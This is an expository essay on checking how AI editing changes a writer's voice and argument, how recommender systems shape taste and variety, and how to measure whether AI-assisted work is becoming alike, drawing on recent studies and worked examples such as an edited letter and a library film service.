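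*Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (Goto, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) describes a method that has one model produce several corrected versions of a text and keeps only the edits that recur in enough of them. This removes erratic changes but not habitual ones. If the model turns "can't" into "cannot" in every version, the method will keep that edit.

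### Grammar edits that changed the argument

To know whether a model has changed a text too much, we need to know how much a person would have changed it. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) takes this baseline from 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT. An expert commented on each essay, and the student then revised it. The researchers gave the first drafts and the same comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with five instructions: improve the essay generally, make minimal edits, correct only the grammar, finish the essay, or expand it.

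The researchers used a program that places texts of similar meaning close together to compare the revised essays. The students' own revisions moved the essays a little, in many directions. The models' edits moved them further and in a common direction, even when the instructions asked for minimal or grammar edits. The kinds of words in the essays changed too.

| | Students' own revision | Models, general revision | Models, minimal edits |
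|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | Usually less than 5% either way | Up 57–90% | Up 40–87% |
| Pronouns | Usually less than 5% either way | Down 40–60% | Down 31–56% |

One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America wasn't ready for them. Asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that the drawbacks don't outweigh the benefits, and that America isn't ready until it can introduce the cars efficiently. The edit dropped the "perhaps", added a condition and reversed the student's reason, so the conclusion no longer follows from it.

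The test was a little unfair to the models because some of the expert comments asked for better claims and evidence, which conflicts with an instruction to correct only grammar. But the models added even more emotional language when the researchers left the comments out, so the comments can't explain all of the changes. The students are also a lenient baseline, since someone who changes little may be tired rather than faithful to the draft. All three models were small, cheap versions, so their results may not hold for the best ones.

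Abdulhai and colleagues also ran a trial in which 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Of these, 55 could use GPT-4o mini as they liked, and 27 of them relied on it heavily. The heavy users were 68.9% more likely than the 45 people without AI to write an essay that took neither side. This is a relative increase, so if 30 in 100 unaided essays were neutral, about 51 in 100 of the heavy users' essays would be.

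The heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice. The reported test statistics imply gaps of about 0.5 and 1.4 standard deviations, and researchers conventionally call 0.8 large. Even so, the heavy users were as satisfied with their essays as the people who wrote alone.

The researchers randomly assigned access to the AI, but participants chose how heavily to use it. Someone with no strong opinion about money has less to write and more reason to let a model write it, so some of the heavy users' essays might have been neutral anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access with all 45 who didn't would avoid this problem, though it would make any effect look smaller. The loss of voice is easier to believe, because an essay written mostly by a model is unlikely to sound like the person who submitted it. People who used the model only for advice or information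 wrote essays much like those of the unaided group.

### Asking a model to keep the voice

*Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) found the same tendency in three larger models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Van Nuenen gave the models 300 personal stories, averaging 244 words, and asked them to improve each story, to rewrite it, or to improve it while preserving the author's voice. He then measured 13 features of style, such as word length and the use of "I".

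When asked to improve the stories, all three models moved each of the 13 features in the same direction as one another. Contractions fell by 31%, commas rose by 67%, and the share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. The size of the change depended heavily on the model, averaging 0.60 standard deviations for GPT-5.4, 1.29 for Claude and 1.45 for Gemini.

Asking models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average change by only 32%, from 1.11 to 0.76. It did more to prevent additions, such as emotional words, than removals, such as "I" and small connecting words. Sometimes the request had the opposite effect. One writer had messaged a stranger who seemed unhappy, and explained plainly that they liked to keep people happy, "including strangers". Claude, asked to preserve the writer's voice, added "Something inside me shifted" and "Maybe especially strangers."

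Van Nuenen argues that the models changed form more than content, citing a program that scored the similarity in meaning between originals and rewrites at 0.84 to 0.90, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of texts. Abdulhai and colleagues drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the essays they studied. Such a score can't settle the disagreement, because swapping "benefits" and "drawbacks" in a sentence keeps almost all its words but reverses the argument. Someone has to read both versions to check whether the meaning changed.

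Van Nuenen had no human-edited versions of the stories for comparison, and none of his instructions asked only for corrections. A human editor asked to "improve" a story would also remove some repetition and add some commas, so the results are best read as a warning about asking for a story to be "improved".

### The metric or the writer

People can also let a model write a draft and then edit it to sound like themselves. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested this with 81 people, using kinds of writing where personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows and apologies. Each person wrote some pieces alone. For other pieces, they listed the details, received a draft from OpenAI's o4-mini, and edited it.

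The researchers measured style with a model that recognises authors by their writing habits. The table gives the differences as Hedges' g, which is also measured in standard deviations.

| Comparison | g |
|---|---|
| Editing brought the draft closer to the person's own unaided writing | 0.55 |
| Editing made the draft less like AI text | −0.41 |
| The edited text was still less like the person's unaided writing than like AI text | −1.43 |
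| Different people's edited texts were more alike than their unaided texts | 1.42 |
| The writers rated their edited text as more representative of them than their unaided text | 0.01 |

The last row shows practically no difference. The writers felt that the edited drafts represented them as well as what they had written alone, and 58 of the 81 said they would choose to work this way again.

There are reasons to doubt the metric here. It compared each person's edited text with pieces they had written for other tasks, but people write apologies differently from wedding vows. Text edited from someone else's draft will also stay close to that draft, whoever wrote it. A person editing a friend's draft would probably keep some of the friend's style, but the study had no such comparison. The metric's scores correlated only weakly (0.244) with the writers' own ratings.

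The edits also show that "human" style varies from person to person. One person cut "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" to "an amazing man". Another added the cliché "She will forever be a part of our lives." Anyone who removed the second writer's sentence to make the text more authentic would be replacing her taste with their own.

But the writers' judgment has weaknesses too. They used invented details and never delivered the vows or apologies, so no partner could notice an unfamiliar phrase. They may also have looked only for well-known signs of AI, such as "delve", and missed the rest. In *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), differences between AI-written and human-written abstracts remained after people made an average of 300 edits to each.

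The case against relying on the writer is stronger for opinions. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs on political questions, then to edit an AI version until it reflected their views. Participants changed the AI version only 23% of the time, and preferred it to their own paragraph 63% of the time. About 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. On 100-point scales, the AI-assisted paragraphs seemed 9.5 points clearer, but their writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident.

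The writers had said they wouldn't want AI to make them seem more extreme. In a follow-up study, warning writers that it might do so didn't change how often they edited the AI's text or how often they preferred it. The researchers also tried generating several AI versions and choosing the one whose stance seemed closest to the writer's. That roughly halved the effect on extremeness, but people then preferred the AI version only 49% of the time, down from 59%. The clarity they liked and the extremeness they disliked seem to come partly from the same wording.

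The writer should make the final decision about whether an edited text sounds like them, because it will appear under their name. A metric can help by flagging specific changes, such as twelve removed contractions, for the writer to review. The writer should also ask a reader what the text claims and how firmly, because the writer already knows the intended meaning and may not notice where the text says something else. Metrics matter most for measuring variety across many authors, which no single writer can see.

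### Readers who prefer the AI version

Many readers like AI prose, and a writer may reasonably want what readers like. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked graduates of creative writing programmes and three AI models to write short passages in the style of 50 well-known authors. Readers then compared the passages without knowing who had written them.

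The researchers report odds ratios as extreme as 0.13, which they describe as an eight-fold preference for human writing. These ratios divide the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, which gives the square of the ordinary odds. For writing quality, the preference looks smaller when expressed as how often each passage was chosen.

| Readers | Chose the AI passage, ordinary prompt | Chose the AI passage, model trained on the author's books |
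|---|---|---|
| 28 trained writers | 27% | 58% |
| 516 college-educated general readers | 57% | 70% |

Trained writers mostly rejected the AI passages produced with an ordinary prompt, while general readers slightly preferred them. Both groups preferred the AI passages after GPT-4o was trained on an author's complete works, apparently because the training removed clichés and other patterns typical of AI writing. A model can therefore learn style, but few people have published enough books to train one on. The human writers were also imitating somebody else, so the test doesn't show that readers would prefer AI prose to a writer's own voice.

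In some kinds of writing, such as scientific abstracts, a writer loses little by sounding like everyone else. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2025) had researchers edit abstracts for an imaginary conference. Reviewers who didn't know the source were no less likely to accept the abstracts that AI had drafted.

In experiments described in the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, telling people that AI was involved lowered their ratings of identical creative writing by an average of 6.2%. Wedding guests might react the same way to a couple's vows if they knew AI was involved, so blind tests don't fully predict how an audience will respond.

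### Writing in a second language

People who write in a second language have the most to gain from editing. *The Crutch or the Ceiling?* (2026) cites studies in which students learning English, especially weaker writers, improved their grammar, spelling, punctuation and vocabulary with AI. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) reports that biomedical papers written with AI more often have first authors based outside English-speaking countries. One plausible reason is that AI spares them the cost of a human editor. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, AI assistance roughly quadrupled the odds that a reader would take the writer for a native speaker.

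However, the same edits can remove something the writer wanted to keep. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) trained models to identify an author's native language from a scientific abstract, choosing among eight groups. On abstracts from before 2016, one model scored 0.73, where 1 is perfect. After GPT-4o edited those abstracts, with instructions ranging from light proofreading to full rewriting, the score fell to 0.46. The model correctly classified 56% of British authors' abstracts before the edits and 11% afterwards, and often classified the edited ones as American.

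Much of this levelling happened before chatbots. On unedited abstracts, the score fell from 0.73 before 2016 to 0.64 in 2016–2022, when machine translation improved, and only to 0.62 after that. A chemist may be delighted that reviewers no longer notice traces of Korean in her English, while a novelist may have built a style on such traces. The system can't tell from the text which writer wants to keep them, so it has to ask.

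The help is also unequal. *Lost in Translation* (2026) tested 34 open models and found that less fluent requests got slightly worse responses. Help with a text also doesn't necessarily improve the person's own writing. A meta-analysis, *Can algorithm-based feedback help students to write better?* (2026), found no significant effect of ChatGPT's feedback and little carry-over to new writing tasks.

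### A procedure for checking an edit

The following steps suit a letter, an essay or a chapter. The numbers are rough suggestions.

1. Say which kind of edit you allow, and list what the system must leave alone. "Correct spelling and grammar. Keep my contractions, my word order and every 'maybe'" gives you something to check, unlike "keep my voice".

2. Save the original, and start each new round from a version that the writer has approved. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), leading models had damaged an average of 25% of a document's content after 20 rounds of work. Those documents included code and music notation, so the figure for ordinary prose may differ.

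3. Compare the versions with a program that marks every difference, and don't rely on the system's own summary of its changes. Label each change as correction, style, claim or stance. If more than a third go beyond what you allowed, discard the edit and ask again.

4. Check the claims and the stance. Look at every number, name, date and "not", and at words such as "most", "probably" and "because". For anything that argues a case, give the original to one person and the edited version to another, and ask each what the writer believes and how strongly.

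5. Compare the style with at least three earlier pieces of the same kind that the writer wrote without AI. Look for habits such as contractions, sentence length and favourite words. Earlier work can also show whether an odd phrase is a slip or a habit.

6. Have the writer go through the changes one by one, with the original wording as the default. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes a tool in which accepting a suggestion took the least effort, and people often kept wording that they merely didn't disagree with. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) recommends showing suggestions in grey until the writer deliberately accepts them. In a long text, the writer can accept plain spelling corrections as a group.

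7. Read the finished version from start to finish and repeat the comparison with earlier work. Forty changes may each be harmless and still add up to someone else's style.

### One letter, eight changes

Suppose Denise, who is 71, wants to send this letter to her local paper:

> I been going to the Monday swim since they did my hip. I'm not saying the council is wrong about the money, it probably is short. But there's eleven of us most weeks, and for four of us its the only day we talk to anybody. Maybe close the café instead. I don't know what that saves. I do know who won't come on a Thursday.

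She asks a system to correct the mistakes and change nothing else. The reply is invented, but every change in it is of a kind that the studies describe:

> I have been attending the Monday swim since my hip operation. The council is right that money is short, but eleven of us come every week, and for many of us it is the only day we talk to anybody. The council should close the café instead. I do not know how much that would save, but I know people who will not come on a Thursday.

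The edited text reads smoothly, and Denise at first thinks it sounds better than hers. Her grandson marks the differences and goes through them with her. He also brings three letters she sent to the newspaper before she used AI.

| Denise wrote | The system wrote | Kind of change | Her decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I been going | I have been attending | Correction and style | "I've been going", as in her earlier letters |
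| since they did my hip | since my hip operation | Style | Keep hers |
| I'm not saying the council is wrong about the money, it probably is short | The council is right that money is short | Stance | Keep hers |
| there's eleven of us most weeks | eleven of us come every week | Claim | Keep hers |
| for four of us | for many | Claim | Keep hers |
| its | it is | Correction | "it's" |
| Maybe close the café | The council should close the café | Stance | Keep hers, after some thought |
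| I don't know what that saves. I do know who won't come | I do not know what that would save, but I do know who will not come | Style | Keep hers |

Only two of the eight changes corrected a mistake, and both corrections were more formal than necessary. "There's eleven of us" isn't standard grammar either, but it stays because her earlier letters include "there's two buses".

The wording about the café takes longer to decide. "Should" is more forceful than "maybe", and a firmer letter might do more to save the swim. Denise is free to be firmer, but she means the "maybe", so it stays. She has no idea what the café earns and doesn't want to answer for a demand she can't defend.

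Denise's grandson then shows her version to a neighbour, who asks what happens on Thursdays. Denise had forgotten to say that the council wants to move the session to Thursdays. No correction would have added that, and the smoother version left it out too. Denise writes "Now they want to move us to Thursdays" after the first sentence and sends the letter.

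## Checking recommendation and curation

A recommendation has no original to compare it with, as an edited letter does. A music service can record that a listener finished a song, but not what she would have played if the service had offered her something else. Checking a recommender therefore requires finding out what people would have chosen under other conditions, and whether they would have been happier with that choice.

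### How a prediction stands in for taste

A recommender selects a few items from a large collection to show a person and puts them in order. Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, describes how recommenders on social media usually work. The system removes posts that break the platform's rules, then narrows the millions that remain to about 500 that might interest the user. It scores each of these by the predicted strength of the user's response. Finally, it adjusts the order, for example so that one creator's posts don't fill the screen.

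The score predicts behaviour, mainly from how similar users responded to similar posts. A simplified formula that Brown quotes gives the chance of a like a weight of one, the chance of a comment three and the chance of a share ten. Expected viewing time raises the score, and signs of clickbait or fake accounts lower it.

Suppose a user has a 50% chance of liking a quiet film of a potter at work, a 2% chance of commenting on it and a 3% chance of sharing it. For a clip of someone smashing the pots, the chances are 5%, 20% and 10%. If the two are equal in everything else, their scores are

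$$\text{potter: } 0.50 + 3 \times 0.02 + 10 \times 0.03 = 0.86$$

$$\text{smashing: } 0.05 + 3 \times 0.20 + 10 \times 0.10 = 1.65$$

The smashing clip scores nearly twice as high, although the user is ten times as likely to like the other clip. Whoever set the weights made a judgment of taste for every user, perhaps without realizing it.

### Folk, jazz and the feedback loop

The recommender then learns from responses to its own choices. Suppose a service plays Ines 100 songs a month, at first half folk and half jazz. She finishes 70% of the folk songs and 50% of the jazz. The service divides each new month's songs between the genres in proportion to the ones she finished the month before. In the first month she finishes 35 folk songs and 25 jazz, so 35/60, or 58%, of the second month's songs are folk. The ratio of folk to jazz grows by a factor of 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, every month.

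| Month | Folk songs played | Jazz songs played | Songs finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| 2 | 58 | 42 | 62 |
| 3 | 66 | 34 | 63 |
| 6 | 84 | 16 | 67 |
| 12 | 98 | 2 | 70 |

Ines's taste hasn't changed, and she would still finish half the jazz songs she heard. But her listening record now looks like that of someone who listens only to folk. The service's figures look good because she finishes more songs than she did at the start.

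One fault in this example is that the service counts finished songs without allowing for how many it played. Correcting that wouldn't necessarily help Ines. If the service compared the completion rates, 70% and 50%, and always played the style with the higher rate, it would drop jazz in the second month.

The loop does more damage if taste takes time to develop. Suppose jazz would become Ines's favourite once she had heard 300 jazz songs. She hears about 226 in the first year and would never hear more than 232, even if the service ran for ever.

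In *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, the economist Samsun Knight describes a model of this problem in which people enjoy a style more as they get used to it, until they have heard too much and grow tired of it. A platform that tests new music for a few weeks will drop styles that people need years to appreciate. It may also treat current preferences as fixed when its own recommendations helped to form them. Its predictions can then be very accurate, but only while it keeps making the same recommendations.

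Knight concludes that a somewhat less accurate recommender can leave listeners better off, because its mistakes give them a break from overplayed styles and introduce them to unfamiliar ones. Too much randomness makes things worse again. His example is hip-hop, which began at parties in the Bronx in the 1970s and which an algorithm might have dropped after a poor first test. But radio stations run by people were also reluctant to play hip-hop for years, so the example counts against cautious gatekeepers, whether human or algorithmic. The model also doesn't show how much randomness a real service should add.

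A field experiment suggests that real recommenders miss tastes in this way. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a short-video platform that wanted people to use it less at night. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking of videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed. Late-night use rose by 14.75%, and the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

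The researchers' explanation is that the recommender had not shown some users enough celebrity videos to learn that they liked them. The campaign supplied the missing data, and the system went on recommending related videos. This is encouraging for anyone who wants recommenders to try unfamiliar things. But the campaign also kept people up at three in the morning, and it was still a success by the platform's usual measure, so that measure may be a poor way to judge such attempts.

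### What a click leaves out

Brown lists several reasons why someone might watch a video for twelve seconds. They may enjoy such videos, or the video may have caught their eye although they consider it a waste of time. They may hate it, or their spouse may have started talking to them. A recommender that records only the twelve seconds can't distinguish between these reasons.

Brown makes a larger point using Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, which people simply have, and second-order desires, which are about what to want. For example, someone can want to watch another episode and wish they didn't. IAI's *The world as will and streams* calls aesthetic weakness of will "basically the business model of Netflix".

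There is evidence that such conflicts are common. In an experiment that Brown cites, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song gave people a way to set limits on their phone use that were hard to override. Although participants weren't paid to use it, 78% set binding limits, and screen time fell by 22 minutes a day.

*Like It or Not* (Khosrowi and Beck, 2026) questions the usual justification for recommenders, that they estimate people's preferences and make people better off by satisfying those preferences. If people's preferences conflict, a developer can't decide what to build just by aiming to satisfy them.

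Behaviour is still some evidence of what people like, and finishing a three-hour film is much better evidence than opening it. Asking people can also mislead, because some will give five stars to a documentary they think they ought to like and then watch a soap opera. Engagement is most useful for finding failures, such as songs that nearly everyone skips, and much less useful for deciding which of two popular things is better.

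### Captivation and self-discovery

Streaming has given people far more to choose from than they can manage, and platforms offer recommenders as the solution. In *Algorithmic Recommendation and Aesthetic Flourishing* (*Journal of Aesthetics and Art Criticism*, 2026), the philosopher Anthony Cross argues that relying on recommenders too much can reduce people's aesthetic autonomy, their exploration and the satisfaction they get from art. He largely blames systems built to captivate. These recommend things that are attractive and effortless at first, and over time they reshape people's tastes in ways that tie people to the platform.

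These three harms need different evidence. Researchers can measure how widely people explore and ask them how satisfied they are. Autonomy is harder to assess. If it means working out one's own judgment of a work, as Nguyen thinks, a recommendation need not reduce it, because someone can still think hard about a song that a machine picked for them. The autonomy argument is more convincing against features such as autoplay, which starts the next episode before the viewer has had time to think about the last one. Cross also considers whether people can use recommenders in better ways, so he isn't simply telling them to stop.

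Brown is more hopeful, because recommendations can teach people something about themselves. The BBC journalist Ellie House noticed that Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters, and that Spotify had offered her a playlist it called "sapphic". This led her to realise that she was bisexual. Brown thinks this was reasonable because House treated the recommendations as a reason to ask a question and answered it herself.

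People may guess wrongly why a recommender shows them something. In one of Brown's invented cases, a progressive Muslim woman sees posts aimed at conservative Muslims, concludes that she behaves like a conservative, and distances herself from her family. She actually sees the posts because of the neighbourhood she lives in. Brown therefore wants recommenders to explain what they mean by "users like you", though he admits that nobody yet knows how to explain the most complex recommenders properly.

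Another reply to Cross is that recommenders lead people to works they would never have found otherwise. This is surely true of some people and some works, but the evidence often concerns streaming as a whole. For example, one study of listeners across several platforms found that taking up streaming increased the amount and variety of music they heard. But streaming also gives people millions of songs for a fixed price, so they might have explored just as much with only a search box.

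What recommenders replaced also matters. *Follow the guides* (2021) compared people's streaming histories with the programming of popular French radio stations. The stations generally repeated songs more than the listeners did, but they often played more songs by less popular artists. Jonathan Gingerich argues in *Is Spotify Bad for Democracy?* that AI recommendations weaken people's direct and spontaneous engagement with varied culture, and with it their shared control over the values that circulate in a society. Such comparisons don't measure that loss. Radio listeners didn't choose the songs either, but everyone in a town heard the same ones and could argue about them.

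### One person's variety and an audience's

People who disagree about whether recommenders reduce variety are often measuring different things. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, give an example in which four users each choose a different work. A recommender then leads all four to choose the same two of those works. Each user now chooses two works instead of one, but the number chosen across the group falls from four to two.

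A common measure of concentration is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), calculated by squaring each work's share of people's choices and adding the results. It is 1 if every choice is the same work, and lower when choices are more spread out.

| | What the four users choose | HHI for each user | HHI for all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | A, B, C and D, one each | 1 | 4 × 0.25² = 0.25 |
| After | A and B for everyone | 2 × 0.5² = 0.5 | 2 × 0.5² = 0.5 |

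Each user now sees more variety, while the audience as a whole sees less. The reverse can also happen if a recommender finds each person a niche and keeps them in it. So anyone making a claim about variety has to specify whether they mean variety for each user or across the whole audience.

### What listening records show

*Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) analysed the listening of more than 100 million people in July 2019. It placed every song on a 40-dimensional map, where songs that often appear in the same playlists are close together. A listener's score is the average similarity between their songs and the centre of their listening. Someone who plays one song all month scores 1, while someone who divides their time equally between two completely unrelated songs scores 0.71.

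Nearly all Spotify users listened to more varied music when they picked it themselves than when Spotify picked it. Users whose listening had become more varied since July 2018 had also moved away from Spotify's picks. Users with varied taste were up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave Spotify than equally active users with narrow taste, which gives the company a possible commercial reason to care about variety.

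Anderson and colleagues stress that these are associations. People may leave background music to the service and search for music themselves when they feel adventurous. The category of music picked by the service also included charts and editor-made playlists, so algorithms don't account for all of the difference. The data are from 2019, and the way recommenders work has changed in several ways since then.

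### Experiments that changed the ranking

An experiment can rule out the explanation that people simply differ in how they use recommendations. Holtz and colleagues analysed a 2019 experiment with 852,937 Spotify subscribers who had never streamed a podcast on the service. Everyone saw a row of ten podcasts to try. One randomly chosen group saw the most popular podcasts among people of the same age, gender and country, while the other saw podcasts chosen based on each person's music history. The row disappeared once someone had streamed or followed a podcast.

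The personalized row increased podcast streams by 28.9%. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, the variety of categories in each person's listening fell by 11.5% on the researchers' measure. Differences between people's listening grew by 6%. These two changes in variety are the opposite of those in the example with four users.

The personalized row also persuaded more people to try a podcast, and if those people had narrower interests, they could account for some of the 11.5% drop in variety. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have streamed a podcast with either row, and variety still fell. But these listeners were newcomers in their first two weeks, and someone who finds one good history podcast and sticks with it will seem to have narrow tastes, yet may be perfectly happy. An earlier field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar found a different pattern,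 with no loss of variety for individuals but less variety across the audience. However, it counted products instead of categories and tested different algorithms.

A much larger experiment measured the effects of improving a recommender. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) compared two groups among 8.5 million Netflix subscribers over 60 days in 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other got every improvement Netflix made during the period. The researchers all worked for Netflix.

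With the improved version, the HHI of recommendations across the audience fell by 5.7% and that of plays by 1.2%. The most popular 5% of titles lost share, mostly to moderately popular ones, while the least popular half barely gained. Aridor and colleagues explain that a recommender defaults to hits when it has too little data about a title, and that better methods need less data but still need some. Films that hardly anyone has seen therefore remain hard to match to viewers.

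People also watched 0.37% more hours. They gave 0.57% more positive ratings in total, but the share of their plays that earned a positive rating fell slightly. The researchers suggest that people were trying extra titles further down their list of favourites. A company that reports only the total or only the share will miss either the drop in the share or the additional titles people liked.

Neither experiment had a group without recommendations. Holtz and colleagues compared personalized recommendations with popular ones, and Aridor and colleagues compared a good recommender with a slightly better one. Two weeks or 60 days is also too short to see Ines's jazz disappear.

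### Simulations and audits

Simulations can cover longer periods. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, used real shopping and music records to simulate users who sometimes followed a recommender and sometimes chose for themselves. They retrained the recommender on the results at regular intervals. At the end of a run, users who followed it more often could appear to have more varied habits. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) had reported a similar rise in variety for individuals, but a fall of up to 28% in variety across all users.

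But when Barlacchi and colleagues followed the same users over time, each user's variety fell with every recommender they tried, so a single snapshot can give the wrong impression. The recommender may not be the only cause, however. How often users followed it mostly affected how varied their habits were to begin with, and had little effect on the later decline. When simulated users chose for themselves, 80% of their options were either already popular or ones they had chosen before. People who choose like that might get stuck in their habits even without a recommender.

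An audit examines a real system as it runs. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) audited six months of records from a news app, comparing the topics people said they wanted, the articles the app showed them and the articles they opened. None of the three was an adequate substitute for another. The 1,583 users each saw an average of 60 recommended articles and opened an average of 11 articles. Eleven articles will usually cover fewer topics than 60, even if picked at random. When Park compared equal numbers of articles, the gap in variety shrank, but how concentrated people's clicks were still differed from how concentrated the app's recommendations were.

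People without access to a company's records can check its recommendations using sock puppets, which are programs that imitate users. *Empire Amplifier* (2026) describes an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan that used them to test whether the site steers children towards non-Indigenous content. The method can also test whether showing an interest in something changes what the site offers. It protects real users' privacy, but it can't measure whether they enjoy what is recommended.

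### Chatbots as curators

A language model can choose works from written descriptions, without a record of what someone has clicked on. In 2023 the Nasher Museum of Art at Duke University put on an exhibition for which ChatGPT selected works from the museum's collection. We can't judge from this one show how well a chatbot curates, because visitors had no other selection from the same collection to compare it with, and some may have come mainly to see what a chatbot would do.

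A fairer test would give a curator and a model the same sixty works and the same theme, and ask each to choose twelve. Each visitor would see one of the two selections without knowing who had made it, and a month later the museum would ask what they remembered. The museum should also change the titles of a few works in the records it gives the model. If the model chooses a plain landscape for a show about dreams only after it is retitled *Dream*, the model is relying on the title.

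Chatbots can also let people discuss what they want to watch or hear. Brown describes these conversational recommenders as a way for people to state wishes that their clicks don't reveal. But people tend to ask for what they can already name. House, for example, would probably never have asked for a sapphic playlist. To address this, Brown suggests having the system mention patterns it has found and ask whether the person wants more of the same.

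A written description of someone's taste would give them something to correct. In *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation* (2025), 64 users of the music service Deezer rated, from 1 to 7, how well descriptions generated from their streaming histories matched their taste. They took part during paid working hours, so they may not be typical listeners. A high rating also means little if the description fits almost everyone, as "You enjoy both energetic and reflective music" does. Anyone who repeats the study should therefore include a description of somebody else's taste, without telling the participants, and compare the ratings.

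### Checks for a library's film service

Suppose a public library lends films online to 20,000 members and recommends some on its home page. The librarians want to know whether the recommendations benefit members.

The library first picks 2,000 members at random to go without recommendations for six months. They get a search box and shelves sorted by genre. The films on each shelf are in random order, since an alphabetical list would favour films that start with A. The library compares these members with 2,000 others who keep the recommendations. To compare variety fairly, it draws ten films from each person's record and counts the genres. It then pools equal numbers of films from each group to measure variety across the audience.

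The library also tracks how often the home page shows little-known films, separately from how often people watch them, because it can't tell whether people would watch a film they never see on the page. Even 100 showings may be too few to tell. If one person in 50 who sees a film on the page would watch it, there is a 13% chance that none of the first 100 will. So the library reserves one place in twenty for films drawn at random from the least-borrowed half. This resembles an experiment in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), in which Netflix randomly showed some kinds of title more often to separate the effect of being shown from the effect of being popular.

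Six weeks after a member finishes a film, the library asks whether they are glad they watched it. The library picks the film at random, because members would choose one they remember. Keen members are more likely to answer, so the library checks that the response rate is similar in both groups.

Finally, it tests the controls. Staff create two accounts with the same long history of crime dramas, reset one of them, and compare its home page with that of a new account. If the reset account still gets mostly crime dramas, the reset doesn't work. They also ask for "less crime" on the other account and check it a month later. Members also need a way to keep an evening's viewing out of their record, such as when grandchildren visit. But Brown notes that many users see no value in the controls platforms offer, so the default recommendations need to be good even if the reset works.

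The results below are invented. The first three rows are monthly averages per member.

| | With recommendations | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Films finished | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Glad they watched it | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Not glad, or couldn't remember it | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Genres in ten films | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| Films from the least-borrowed half | 9% | 6% |

The recommendations increase the number of films members finish by 25%, or one extra film a month, which is a clear success by that measure. But on average, members later regard only three in ten of the extra films as worth their time. The recommendations also lead people to more little-known films, though each person sees fewer genres.

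A company that sells subscriptions might be satisfied with this. A library wants people to find little-known films, and has no reason to want them to watch films they won't be glad of. It keeps the recommendations, turns off autoplay and adds a row of films from genres the member hasn't tried. Then it runs the comparison again, because autoplay may have started some of the films people were glad of.

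## Measuring whether many people's work is becoming alike

A library has to pool many members' records to find out whether they are watching the same films. Similarly, finding out whether the things people make with AI systems are becoming alike requires comparing many people's work. Suppose a magazine invites readers to send in short stories about a key, and Leo asks an AI system for an idea. It suggests a girl who inherits a key from her grandmother and goes looking for the door. Leo writes a good story, but he can't tell from it that ninety other entrants also wrote about a grandmother. Only the editor, who reads all the entries, can notice.

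Leo could ask the system for an idea ten times and count how many involve a grandmother. That would show how repetitive the system is, but not how alike the entries will be, because other people will word their requests differently, and some will change or ignore the ideas it gives them.

To measure homogenization, researchers need to give many people the same task, randomly choose who gets AI, and compare the variety within each group. The task has to be the same because stories about keys differ from stories about ships whatever tools people use. The choice has to be random because people who choose to use AI may already have had less unusual ideas. The groups should be equal in size because a larger set of stories will contain more rare ideas. Researchers need the group without AI because people writing about keys on their own will also repeat some ideas, such as grandmothers.

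### Two ways to measure variety

*One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), which examines websites built with AI, defines the diversity of a population as how spread out its members are, or how many effectively distinct types they form, with a separate measure for each.

Researchers usually measure spread with embeddings. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is

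$$\text{similarity}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{|a| \, |b|}$$

where the top multiplies the lists number by number and adds the results, and the bottom multiplies their lengths. Real lists have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose three stories have the lists (3, 4), (4, 3) and (5, 0), each of length 5. The first two have a similarity of (12 + 12)/25, or 0.96. The first and third have 15/25, or 0.60, and the second and third have 20/25, or 0.80. The average is 0.79. If somebody submits a copy of the second story, the average over all six pairs rises to 0.85.

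The other measure is the effective number of ideas. Someone sorts the stories by their main idea and works out each idea's share, *p*. The effective number is

$$\exp\left(-\sum p \ln p\right)$$

Four ideas with equal shares have an effective number of 4. If one idea has a share of 0.8 and two others have 0.1 each, the Shannon entropy (using natural logarithms) is about 0.64, and the effective number, which is its exponential, is about 1.9. Two ideas with equal shares have an effective number of 2, which is nearly the same, so it helps to report the share of the most common idea as well.

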